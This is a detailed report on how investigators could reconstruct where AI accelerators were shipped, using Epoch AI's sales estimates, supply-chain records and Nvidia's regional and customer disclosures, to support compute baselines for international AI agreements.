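# Records for Reconstructing Where AI Accelerators Were Shipped

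## What a shipment record has to show, and how an AI chip reaches its user

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre chip built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of these chips at a time. Governments that may one day want to limit or inspect that work need to know where the chips are. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it is easier to put checkable controls on chips than on data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects.

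Nobody has a full list of the world's AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, wrote that millions existed and that they knew of no central tracking, only public estimates that are often very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a later estimate of 20.2 million from the research group Epoch AI. To find out who holds the chips and where, an investigator has to work backwards through records that companies and governments made for other reasons, such as accounts, customs entries, export licences and delivery notes.

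### Why a baseline needs past shipments

A compute baseline is an agreed starting count of AI accelerators, with their holders and locations, against which the parties to an agreement check later declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter an agreement through holders' own declarations at the start, which leaves inspectors to find whatever nobody declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise want verifiers to check the declared data centres and also to establish that no one has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Visits to declared sites cannot establish the latter. An inspector could confirm that a site holds 10,000 accelerators without learning that its owner has another 2,000 elsewhere. A sales record showing 12,000 delivered to that owner would at least give the inspector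 a reason to look for the rest.

New chips are easier to track than those already sold. By Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips, and a regime could follow each chip from there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance chip at manufacture and logging its serial number, its owner and each later transfer in a central database. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for a chip at each stage. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is held responsible. The millions of chips already sold have no such record. Someone would have to reconstruct it, though perhaps only once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if new chips can no longer reach unmonitored buyers, states need to search for hidden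 chips only when the agreement begins.

### What one draft agreement asks for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. The treaty would bring every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents into monitored facilities. A chip's H100 equivalent, or H100e, is the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing performance; sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days each country would submit a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips in those clusters, with serial numbers where available. The paper cites as its precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties supplied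 inventories of their capital ships, though battleships were much easier to track than chips.

An appendix explains how to check the register. Governments would collect sales records for "the previous few years" from chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei and start-ups such as Cerebras), server makers (Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo) and distributors. Each country's authorities would see the complete records and compare them with the clusters that owners had declared. Foreign inspectors would check only limited samples.

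*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a data centre able to train a leading model needs so many chips that random audits would probably catch a diversion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the sales files for one country cover a million accelerators and a buyer has diverted 5,000 of them, or half of one per cent. An inspector who picks 600 at random and follows each to its rack has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one diverted chip, since 1 − 0.995^600 is roughly 0.95. If the buyer diverted only 100, the inspector would need about 30,000 checks for the same chance. Even a very large sample cannot reveal an unrecorded sale, because the inspector picks only from chips in the files.

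Scher and colleagues rate their own method, supply-chain tracking, "very useful" to a country's own authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100e and above, but only "somewhat useful" at 100 and at 16. For international verification, they rate it very useful down to 16. This is odd, since foreign inspectors would see samples of the same records, though perhaps the higher rating reflects how few other tools they would have. Both ratings are estimates by people who support the scheme, and the domestic one looks like the safer guide.

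Under the proposed timetable, authorities would have all clusters above 1,000 H100e under monitoring by day 10, relying heavily on server makers and their sales networks. Ten days is too short to gather several years of invoices from dozens of companies, so most of the reconstruction would have to happen before the agreement took effect.

### From the factory to the data centre

The records differ so much because a chip changes hands, and often changes form, several times before anyone switches it on.

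Nvidia designs accelerators, but other companies manufacture them. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The designer's purchase orders and the factory's production records document this stage. The companies keep these records internal. Because so few firms take part, the records cover nearly all of Nvidia's accelerators.

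The packaged modules then go to a server maker, a company that builds chips into servers or racks under its own brand, like Dell, or on contract, like Foxconn. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this part of the chain as much harder to trace because of the number of components, and places it in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. The designer sends the server maker an invoice, and each company keeps a copy. If the modules cross a border, the importing country's customs service has an entry for them. The server maker's build records show which modules went into which servers.

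Assembly also changes what counts as a unit in the paperwork. One server commonly holds eight accelerators, and one system in Nvidia's Blackwell generation connects 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. A line reading "1 unit" on a delivery note could therefore mean one chip, eight or 72.

Customers can then buy the chips from the chip designer, from server makers, or through distributors and resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The few big distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They sell instead to a much more scattered network of small resellers around the world. Each sale produces a purchase order and an invoice, and sometimes a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. The seller and buyer hold these documents, so when a chip passes through three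 intermediaries between designer and user, its records are spread across five companies.

Nvidia distinguishes between direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, and indirect customers, which get its chips through a direct customer. *Segment Information*, a note in its accounts for the year to January 2026, lists distributors, server makers and system integrators among the direct customers, and puts cloud companies and AI model makers in both groups. The note attributes 22 per cent of the year's revenue to one direct customer and 14 per cent to another, without naming them. Those percentages don't show whether either customer runs the chips itself or builds servers for other firms.

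Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight agent electronically files the shipment details, the item's export-control classification (ECCN) and any licence. The Census Bureau, the customs service and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, can see the filings. The carrier issues an air waybill or, for sea freight, a bill of lading. Either document describes the contents and names the parties, and the carrier, sender and recipient all have copies.

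On delivery, the warehouse or data centre writes a receiving report. After that, the operator's inventory log is the only routine document that shows which building a chip is in. US record-keeping rules do not generally require that log, according to Avellar and Grunewald. However, a small class of approved foreign data centres must keep one and report to BIS twice a year. For everyone else, the US government's files show total shipments over time but not what is on site today.

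Records become scarcer once chips are installed. Chips may later move because staff replace them or owners sell them. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that staff at a US academic computing centre each year physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of the 1,056 Nvidia chips studied. Under US rules, the designer and the server maker are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells chips on, unless they know that the buyer plans to divert them. They must, however, make inquiries if a transaction shows warning signs. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that the rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but that gaps in enforcement remain. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them requires access to that company's records and perhaps a visit.

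Epoch AI adds up allegations of diverted or missing chips to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about a quarter of its estimate of the computing power that China legally imported or made at home. It does not treat this as an upper limit. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They also expect that even a secret government programme will have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. That may well be true of the first sale, but it helps much less if the records stop at a reseller that has since closed.

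### One order in three countries

In an invented example, Halden Cloud, which rents out AI computing, wants 4,000 accelerators for a new data centre in Sweden. It buys 500 eight-chip servers from a server maker in Taiwan, which assembles them in Mexico. The invoice goes to Halden's purchasing office in Ireland. The server maker delivers to a warehouse in the Netherlands, where a contractor fits the servers into racks, and trucks take the racks to Sweden. Ireland is the billing location, the Netherlands is the shipping location, and Sweden is the installation location. The server maker is the chip designer's direct customer, and Halden is an indirect customer.

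Nothing about this is suspicious, yet no ordinary record of the sale places the chips in Sweden. The server maker's ledger, sorted by invoice address, lists them under Ireland. Dutch customs recorded an import from Mexico. Swedish customs have no record, because goods move between EU countries without a customs entry. If the modules flew straight from Taiwan to Mexico, there is no US export filing. The designer's sales records add Taiwan, where it invoiced the server maker, and Mexico, where it shipped the modules to the factory. Someone who added up all five locations without noticing that they describe one order would count 20,000 accelerators instead of 4,000.

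Company accounts can use another location, the customer's headquarters. Nvidia now assigns its revenue to countries by headquarters location, and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere.

### Judging a source

Completeness is the share of shipments that a source covers. The designer's accounts cover every chip it sold, including Halden's 4,000, while Dutch customs data cover only chips that entered through the Netherlands. Measuring completeness requires a total to divide by, so outside estimates of sales, such as Epoch AI's, are needed first.

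Granularity is how finely a source describes each shipment. An annual revenue figure is coarse, while a receiving report with a date, an address and a list of serial numbers is about as fine as records get. Owners are easier to identify than buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to an owning company, but had identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total, in a search limited to large sites. Fine records also tend to cover less. Halden's inventory log would show which rack holds each of the company's chips, but would not cover other companies' chips.

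Durability is how long a source survives in usable form. The law sets a minimum retention period for some records but not for many others. A file can also survive but become unusable, for instance when the serial numbers are in a database that nobody can open any more.

A source can pass all three tests and still be inaccessible. Anyone can read company accounts, published trade statistics and court filings. Governments can also demand export filings, licence files and customs entries, as well as sales records if they have the legal power to compel them. Avellar and Grunewald find that BIS already has authority to review the shipping documents behind an export, though it is unclear how systematically it does so. Build records, inventory logs and small resellers' sales files normally stay with the company that made them unless a law, court or contract requires their disclosure.

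Access to a record also depends on which government has the power to demand it. The US government can demand a US exporter's records fairly easily, but in practice it needs Malaysia's help to get those of a reseller there. Foreign inspectors working under an agreement would start with public material and whatever the other side chose, or had promised, to show them.

The sources in the following sections cover commercial shipments of data-centre accelerators. They leave out gaming chips, which are a different market with millions of private buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude gaming chips, though they leave open whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. The omission is modest by revenue, since gaming brought Nvidia $16.0 billion in the year to January 2026, against $193.7 billion from data centres. Accelerators that a company orders for its own use, as Google has long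 done with the TPU, are a harder gap to fill. Distributors and resellers never handle those chips, so their records cannot help find them.

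## Establishing how many accelerators were sold

The reconstruction starts with the total number of accelerators sold. Without it, an investigator who has traced eight million to their owners cannot tell whether the work is nearly finished or only half done. Subtracting the traced chips from the total gives the unaccounted stock, the chips that designers sold but that no record ties to a holder or a place. Any error in the total causes an equally large error in the unaccounted stock.

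A total can also expose mistakes in the tracing. Epoch AI keeps one dataset of chip sales and another of chip owners. In April 2026 it corrected an error in the owners dataset, where it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the leftover category, "Other". The error had inflated the count by about a million H100 equivalents, around 5 per cent of the total, and correcting it made the two datasets agree.

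Chip designers rarely publish unit sales, so the group estimates them for six companies: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. The evidence is best for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60 per cent of the computing power.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's accounts give its revenue but not the number of chips it sold. Epoch AI calculates that number for each type of chip by dividing revenue by price.

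Epoch AI's model starts from the "compute" line of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which covers accelerators and the servers that Nvidia sells around them, but not networking equipment. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the following year and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI had no such split for the year to January 2023, so it assumes that compute made up three quarters of data-centre revenue, or $11.3 billion. The line also includes software and rented cloud computing, which brought in only about $2 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 per cent of the line as hardware.

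Nvidia does not consistently break down its data-centre compute revenue by chip. Epoch AI infers the split mostly from executives' remarks on quarterly results, some of which are precise. Nvidia put revenue from Blackwell, the generation it launched in late 2024, at $11 billion for the quarter to January 2025 and at nearly 70 per cent of data-centre compute revenue for the following quarter. Otherwise, Epoch AI uses launch dates and China's share of sales, since Nvidia sold cut-down versions such as the H20 there. It groups the H200, an H100 with more memory, with the H100, and the B100 with the B200. It counts the L40, a lesser data-centre chip, as zero.

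Prices are harder to determine. The last flagship AI product for which Nvidia published a list price may have been a server from 2020. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a price range for each chip.

| Chip | First shipped | Price range in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | late 2022 | $27,000–35,000 in 2023; $25,000–32,000 in 2024; $22,000–30,000 in 2025 |
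| H20 (for China) | February 2024 | $10,000–15,000 in 2024; $10,000–13,000 in 2025 |
| B200 | late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Reports of the H100's price in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. Some of that spread probably comes from confusing chip prices with server prices. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone. However, Nvidia sells only a minority of its chips in finished servers, and server makers assemble most of the rest into servers themselves. The model therefore uses wider price ranges instead of a separate correction for servers.

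Dividing the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue by $42,000 a chip gives about 262,000 chips, and dividing it by $33,000 gives about 333,000. The model repeats this for every chip and quarter and reports a median with a 90 per cent interval. Because Nvidia's financial year ends in January, the model then spreads sales evenly across each fiscal quarter to convert them to calendar quarters. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, H100 and H200 sales in the last quarter of 2024 total 681,000, with an interval of 580,000 to 797,000.

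Nvidia has never published how many of the pair were H200s, so counting H200s alone requires an estimate of their share. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to six public data points, including shipment reports from the market research firm TrendForce and an export rule that implied about 2 million H200s in all. Those points put the H200 at about 5 per cent of the pair's shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 55 per cent by the end of that year and 85 per cent in early 2025. This is a reasonable guess at the mix, but it isn't based on serial numbers or invoices.

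### Nvidia's own unit figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures in late 2025 that can be used to check sales estimates. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) for $100 billion through October 2025, excluding China. His figure for Blackwell works out to 3 million chips.

Huang's Hopper figures imply an average of $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion by multiplying Nvidia's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, which Huang probably would not have rounded down to 4 million. At about $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million, which he might have rounded to 4 million.

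Rounding in the $100 billion could therefore explain part of the difference. The $126 billion may also include revenue from servers and server parts that Huang left out. It would also include L40 sales, which are set to zero in the model, but the one forecast Epoch AI cites put them at only $2 to 3 billion for 2023. Software revenue could be higher than assumed in the model, or the shares assigned to the A100 and to Blackwell could be too low.

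The model's estimate is 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8 per cent above Huang's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang's figure helped to set the model's result. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The corrected model's total was higher than the number of Hopper chips Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back almost to where it had been.

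Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but according to its small print, Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and each Blackwell chip contains two, so by the usual count there were 3 million GPUs. A reader who missed the small print would overstate Nvidia's Blackwell sales by a factor of two and count 144 accelerators in a rack that holds 72.

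The model's estimate is 2.54 million, about 15 per cent below the disclosure. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because 2.54 million chips contain about 5 million dies, not 6 million, and the head of a listed company would be more likely to round sales down than up. Epoch AI suggests that the prices it used may be too high, because it priced all Blackwell chips as if Nvidia had sold them in GB200 and GB300 systems, and standalone B200s and B100s cost less.

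At the typical prices in the January 2026 table, $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for a B300, the 2.54 million chips come to about $100 billion. For lower prices alone to close the gap to 3 million chips, the average price would have to be about $33,000, which is at the very bottom of the B200's range and well below the B300's.

Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would narrow both gaps. If about $18 billion of the $126 billion in Hopper revenue belonged to Blackwell instead, the Blackwell count would reach 3 million and Hopper revenue would fall to $108 billion. Epoch AI mentions this possibility but points out that Nvidia's remarks on the split in 2025 were fairly specific. A smaller shift combined with somewhat lower prices seems the most likely explanation. Epoch AI has not resolved the difference.

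Huang's figures also exclude the A100 and everything made for China. Those chips total about 2.6 million in the January 2026 table, more than a quarter of Nvidia's total, and about 1.5 million of them are H20s. The H20 count can be checked more loosely, against a Reuters report that analysts put 2024 sales at about 1 million. The table gives 963,000 for that year, but the price used to calculate that number comes partly from the same report, so the two figures are not fully independent.

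### Weaker evidence for the other designers

AMD, like Nvidia, sells its accelerators to outside customers, but it reports revenue from them, under the Instinct name, together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. Epoch AI bases its estimate on two company statements, that Instinct revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024 and $5 billion for that year. For 2025 Epoch AI had to guess Instinct's share of data-centre revenue, which it put at 25 to 40 per cent for the second quarter. It then divides Instinct revenue by prices to estimate the number sold, as it does for Nvidia.

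Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and places the orders with TSMC, so Broadcom's accounts can be used to estimate TPU sales. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Custom accelerators made up around 65 per cent of that revenue, and Google accounted for perhaps 90 per cent of the custom accelerator revenue, or roughly $12 billion. Nobody publishes what Google pays per chip, so the model estimates the price by adding up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and smaller parts and applying an assumed profit margin of 50 to 65 per cent. The estimate for the newest chip in the model, the TPU v7, is about $12,000, although one research firm put the price at $8,000.

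The mix of TPU versions affects estimates of computing power even more than estimates of the number of TPUs. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when Google switched from one version to the next. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5 per cent, and its estimate of their computing power rose by 36 per cent.

Epoch AI made a bigger correction to its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It first estimated volumes at two large data centres from satellite data and company statements, then scaled up to the whole fleet, which gave about 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate to match. "Landed" might mean delivered or running, which leaves an error of perhaps 10 per cent. The evidence for Amazon's older chips is much poorer, with estimates from 200,000 to 1 million,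 but those chips are weak enough that even 1 million of them would make up only a fifth of the computing power in Amazon's own chips. The model leaves out the newer Trainium3.

Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, discloses the most about unit sales. Its annual report says it sold 117,436 chips in 2025 across all products. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for other uses and estimates that roughly 110,000 were Siyuan 590 accelerators. Because the 590 is slow, they equal only about 29,000 H100e, and this figure is uncertain because the chip's specifications are uncertain.

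Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is its weakest, because it has no company figure and must combine outside estimates. For 2025, these range from 200,000 Ascend chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses 800,000, mainly because the SemiAnalysis work is more detailed, and suggests that the government may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Its 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e looks too narrow, since the Commerce Department's count would imply about 150,000 H100e at most. This uncertainty matters for an agreement that includes China, because Huawei is the country's leading domestic designer.

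Epoch AI says it trusts its Amazon estimate least because the central figure rests on indirect evidence. Since Amazon's announcement, the Trainium2 figure no longer rests on indirect evidence.

Other companies also make chips for their own use rather than for sale. Epoch AI's dataset excludes Microsoft's Maia chips and Meta's MTIA chips, of which Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands". Epoch AI thinks the chip families it excludes together account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

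### Checking the count against memory and packaging

Few companies supply advanced packaging or stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so their output limits how many accelerators anyone can build. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the sales estimates as one of its uses.

The check covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI takes its estimate of the chips each company sold in a quarter and dates the parts in them eight to ten weeks earlier, because manufacturers use the parts before the sale. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, then multiplies by the parts in each chip, such as the 288 gigabytes of HBM in a B300 or the 80 in an H100, with an allowance for packages that fail. For supply, it uses Micron's figure of $35 billion for the HBM market in 2025 and industry reports that TSMC's packaging capacity reached 65,000 to 75,000 wafers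 a month by the end of that year.

By these estimates, the four designers used about 90 per cent of the memory supply and 87 per cent of the packaging supply in 2025. If the chip counts were far too high, the chips would need more parts than were supplied, but the full-year estimates stay within supply. In the first quarter, estimated packaging use reaches 99 per cent of supply, and a meaningful share of the simulation's runs exceed the supply.

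Checking packaging data might have caught the Trainium2 error. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year. That forecast fits Amazon's figure of 1.4 million for 2024 and 2025 combined much better than the erroneous 2.5 million does.

The check is less good at finding chips the count missed. The memory left over in 2025 was worth about $3.5 billion, enough at $15 a gigabyte for some 800,000 B300s, though much of it probably went to designers outside the four or into stock. The leftover can still be informative, as in the last quarter of 2024, when it jumped to 36 per cent of supply, or about $2.65 billion, while Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM ahead of US export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December alone, which Epoch AI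 values at $1.3 to 1.7 billion.

Other analysts mostly reach similar figures. TrendForce estimates Nvidia's share of HBM by value in 2025 at 68 per cent, and Epoch AI estimates 69 per cent. For 2024, JP Morgan puts Nvidia's packaging wafers at 192,000 and Epoch AI puts them at 187,000. JP Morgan and Epoch AI differ more on Google's TPUs in 2025, at 96,000 and 81,000 wafers, perhaps because JP Morgan's figure includes Broadcom's other customers. These comparisons are not fully independent confirmation, because the chip volumes on the demand side come from the sales dataset under test and JP Morgan does not publish its method.

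### The total in H100 equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in power that a bare count of them says little about what their owners can do. Epoch AI converts each type by its peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic that AI developers now use widely:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

A TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e, an H20 as 0.15 and a B200 as 2.5. The 2.54 million Blackwell chips therefore equal 6.4 million H100e, and 1.5 million H20s equal about 224,000. Inspectors at a site count physical chips, so a baseline has to record the model and number of chips as well as the H100e.

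The conversion uses paper specifications, and other measures rate chips differently. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's work, a GB300 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H200 in H100e, but about eight times on the group's separate index for running AI agents. In a test with one model, however, the GB300 delivered only about half the throughput the index predicted.

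Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the dataset in January 2026, put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million by the end of 2025, with over 10 million sold that year. It updated its data files on 24 November 2026. According to the Russian report, the computing power of all chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's data imply roughly 12 million H100e in the second quarter of 2025, so the total by mid-2026 was probably around 30 million.

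Even a good estimate of 20 million H100e could be off by 5 per cent, or a million H100e, which is about the top of the range that Scher and colleagues give for H100s smuggled into China. Comparing the records with the total could therefore show that they have missed a large share of the world's accelerators, but it could not reveal a hidden cluster of a few thousand.

The number of accelerators sold also differs somewhat from the number that exist. Epoch AI does not subtract accelerators that owners have retired, but it expects this to make little difference while sales grow this fast. Unsold stock is a larger problem. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and a baseline would have to include those chips even though Nvidia had not yet sold them.

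## Reading regional revenue in company filings

Once investigators have a total, they need to divide it among countries. Company accounts report some revenue by country, but these figures do not necessarily show where the chips went. US accounting rules require a listed company to report domestic and foreign revenue separately, and to list any single foreign country that accounts for a material part. Nvidia's table in 2026 had rows for the United States, Taiwan, China and "Other".

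The rules let a company choose how it assigns sales to countries, such as by billing location, shipping location or customer headquarters, as long as it states the method. Nvidia's table covers everything the company sells, including gaming chips and networking equipment, and does not split a country's revenue by product.

### Two tables for the same year

Until the middle of 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue by billing location. In the quarter ending October 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, and its next annual accounts used the new basis for earlier years too, back to the year ending January 2024. There are therefore two tables for Nvidia's fiscal 2025, the year ending January 2025.

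| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | By billing location | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | not listed | −23.7 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | −3.5 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

At least $27.2 billion, or 21 per cent of the year's revenue, changed rows. No chip moved.

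The biggest change was to Singapore, which had been Nvidia's second-largest market by billing location. Early in 2025 US lawmakers asked whether chips were passing through Singapore on their way to China. In its original annual report for the year, Nvidia wrote that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of revenue by billing location, but shipments to Singapore were less than 2 per cent. In February 2025 the Singaporean minister Tan See Leng told parliament that physical deliveries to the country were under 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

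The Singapore row was a very poor guide to the number of chips in Singapore, but that does not settle whether anyone diverted chips there, because 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue was $2.6 billion, enough to buy about 87,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Nvidia did not publish where it sent the other goods it had billed to Singapore, which would have been far more useful to an investigator.

The China row rose by $7.9 billion, evidently because some companies with headquarters in China or Hong Kong had their invoices sent elsewhere. Much of that increase was probably among the sales billed to Singapore, but this is a guess because Nvidia did not publish how much revenue moved between the rows. On either basis, the China figure leaves out purchases that Chinese users made through a Taiwanese or American server maker. It also includes goods that a Chinese company bought and then used or sold abroad.

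On the new basis, "Other" covers Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states and everywhere else not listed. It came to $4.3 billion in the year to January 2026, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Data centres in those places clearly hold more than 2 per cent of Nvidia's recent output, but their owners mostly buy through companies based in the United States or Taiwan, or are American cloud companies.

Anyone building a longer series has to keep the two methods apart, because figures from before fiscal 2024 exist only by billing location and those from late 2025 onwards only by headquarters. The quarterly filings from before the switch are still public, so the two methods overlap for longer than the annual accounts show. For example, a reader can compare the table in Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to July 2025 with the restated column that Nvidia printed a year later.

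### How a change of buyers moves the table

The new method also has a weakness, because it depends on which company places the order with Nvidia, and customers can change that without changing where the chips go.

Suppose an American cloud company wants 10,000 accelerators for a data centre in Texas. If it buys them from Nvidia and pays a Taiwanese server maker only to assemble the servers, Nvidia records the revenue under the United States. If the server maker buys the accelerators and sells the cloud company finished servers, Nvidia records the same revenue under Taiwan, even though the chips still end up in Texas.

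The revenue split between the United States and Taiwan changed abruptly in Nvidia's quarterly accounts for 2026. The figures for the first two quarters come from its *Form 10-Q* (2026) filings for the quarters to April and July.

| Revenue by headquarters, $ billion | Quarter to July 2025 | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 |
| Taiwan | 8.9 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
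| China, including Hong Kong | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Other | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 46.7 | 81.6 | 96.2 |

Revenue from Taiwan more than doubled in three months, while revenue from the United States fell by $3.7 billion. Taiwan's server makers evidently bought a larger share of Nvidia's output that summer, for customers the table does not identify. The $27 billion of AI equipment was not all for Taiwan's own use. A reader who assumed the table showed where the equipment ended up would conclude that growth in American computing had stopped. The first filing refers to the headquarters of Nvidia's "customers", and the second, more clearly, to those of its "direct customers".

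The China row is harder to explain. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion from customers with headquarters in China, although it shipped no Hopper data-centre products there and had earned nothing from its licences to sell the H200. For the next quarter, Nvidia assumed in its outlook that it would have no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, but the China row rose to $7.9 billion.

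Gaming chips cannot account for all the revenue in the China row. Nvidia divides its revenue into two parts, data centres and "Edge Computing", which covers PCs, consoles, workstations, robots and cars. Edge Computing brought in $7.2 billion worldwide in the quarter to July. Even if Chinese companies had bought all of it, the remaining $0.7 billion in the China row would have come from data-centre products. The true amount was probably much larger, since gamers and carmakers elsewhere also bought Nvidia's chips.

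Some of the revenue may have come from networking equipment, which Nvidia counts as data-centre revenue but not as compute. Some may have come from sales to server makers such as Lenovo, which has its corporate base in Hong Kong and Beijing and sells worldwide, or to Chinese companies' operations abroad. The figure is a good reason to ask which products were sold and where they were delivered, but it is not in itself evidence that anyone broke export rules.

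### What customer-concentration notes reveal

US rules also require a company to disclose each customer that accounts for 10 per cent or more of its revenue. The company does not have to name the customer, and Nvidia chooses not to.

For the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia listed three direct customers that accounted for 21, 17 and 16 per cent of revenue, or about $17 billion, $14 billion and $13 billion. For the quarter to July it listed one, at 16 per cent, or about $15 billion. For the quarter to October, when revenue was $115.8 billion, Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), a news report on the accounts, gives three customers, at 14, 11 and 11 per cent.

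Readers can combine these percentages with the regional table to infer where Nvidia's largest customers have their headquarters, which Nvidia does not state outright. In the quarter to April, each of the three large customers bought more than the $12.0 billion that Nvidia recorded for all of Taiwan, and the totals for China and "Other" were smaller still. All three customers must therefore have had their headquarters in the United States, and together they accounted for about $44 billion of the $63.8 billion in the American row. The largest direct customer in the year to January 2026 must also have had its headquarters there, because its 22 per cent share exceeded Taiwan's total for the year.

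At least two of the three then fell below 10 per cent of revenue, or $9.6 billion, in the quarter to July. The 21 per cent customer must have been one of them, because if it had also been the 16 per cent customer in July, it would have accounted for about 18 per cent of the half-year's revenue, and Nvidia's largest customer share for the half-year is 16 per cent. Even allowing for rounding, the customers that fell below 10 per cent bought at least $10 billion less than in the previous quarter. They may have needed fewer chips, or they may have had server makers place the orders for them. Both explanations are consistent with the accounts, but the second would also explain part of Taiwan's jump.

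An investigator can also use the notes to work out a minimum number of buyers. Only one direct customer bought more than $9.6 billion in the quarter to July, so at least three Taiwanese companies must have shared the $27.0 billion. The investigator could then shortlist likely buyers from the Taiwanese server makers that build Nvidia systems.

The filings also show how much each large customer still owes. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising the accounts for the quarter to October 2025, reports that four direct customers owed 22, 17, 14 and 12 per cent of the money due to Nvidia, or 65 per cent in all. A customer's share of the debt can be high because it bought a lot late in the quarter or because it has longer to pay, so these shares are a weaker guide than shares of revenue to how many chips each customer bought.

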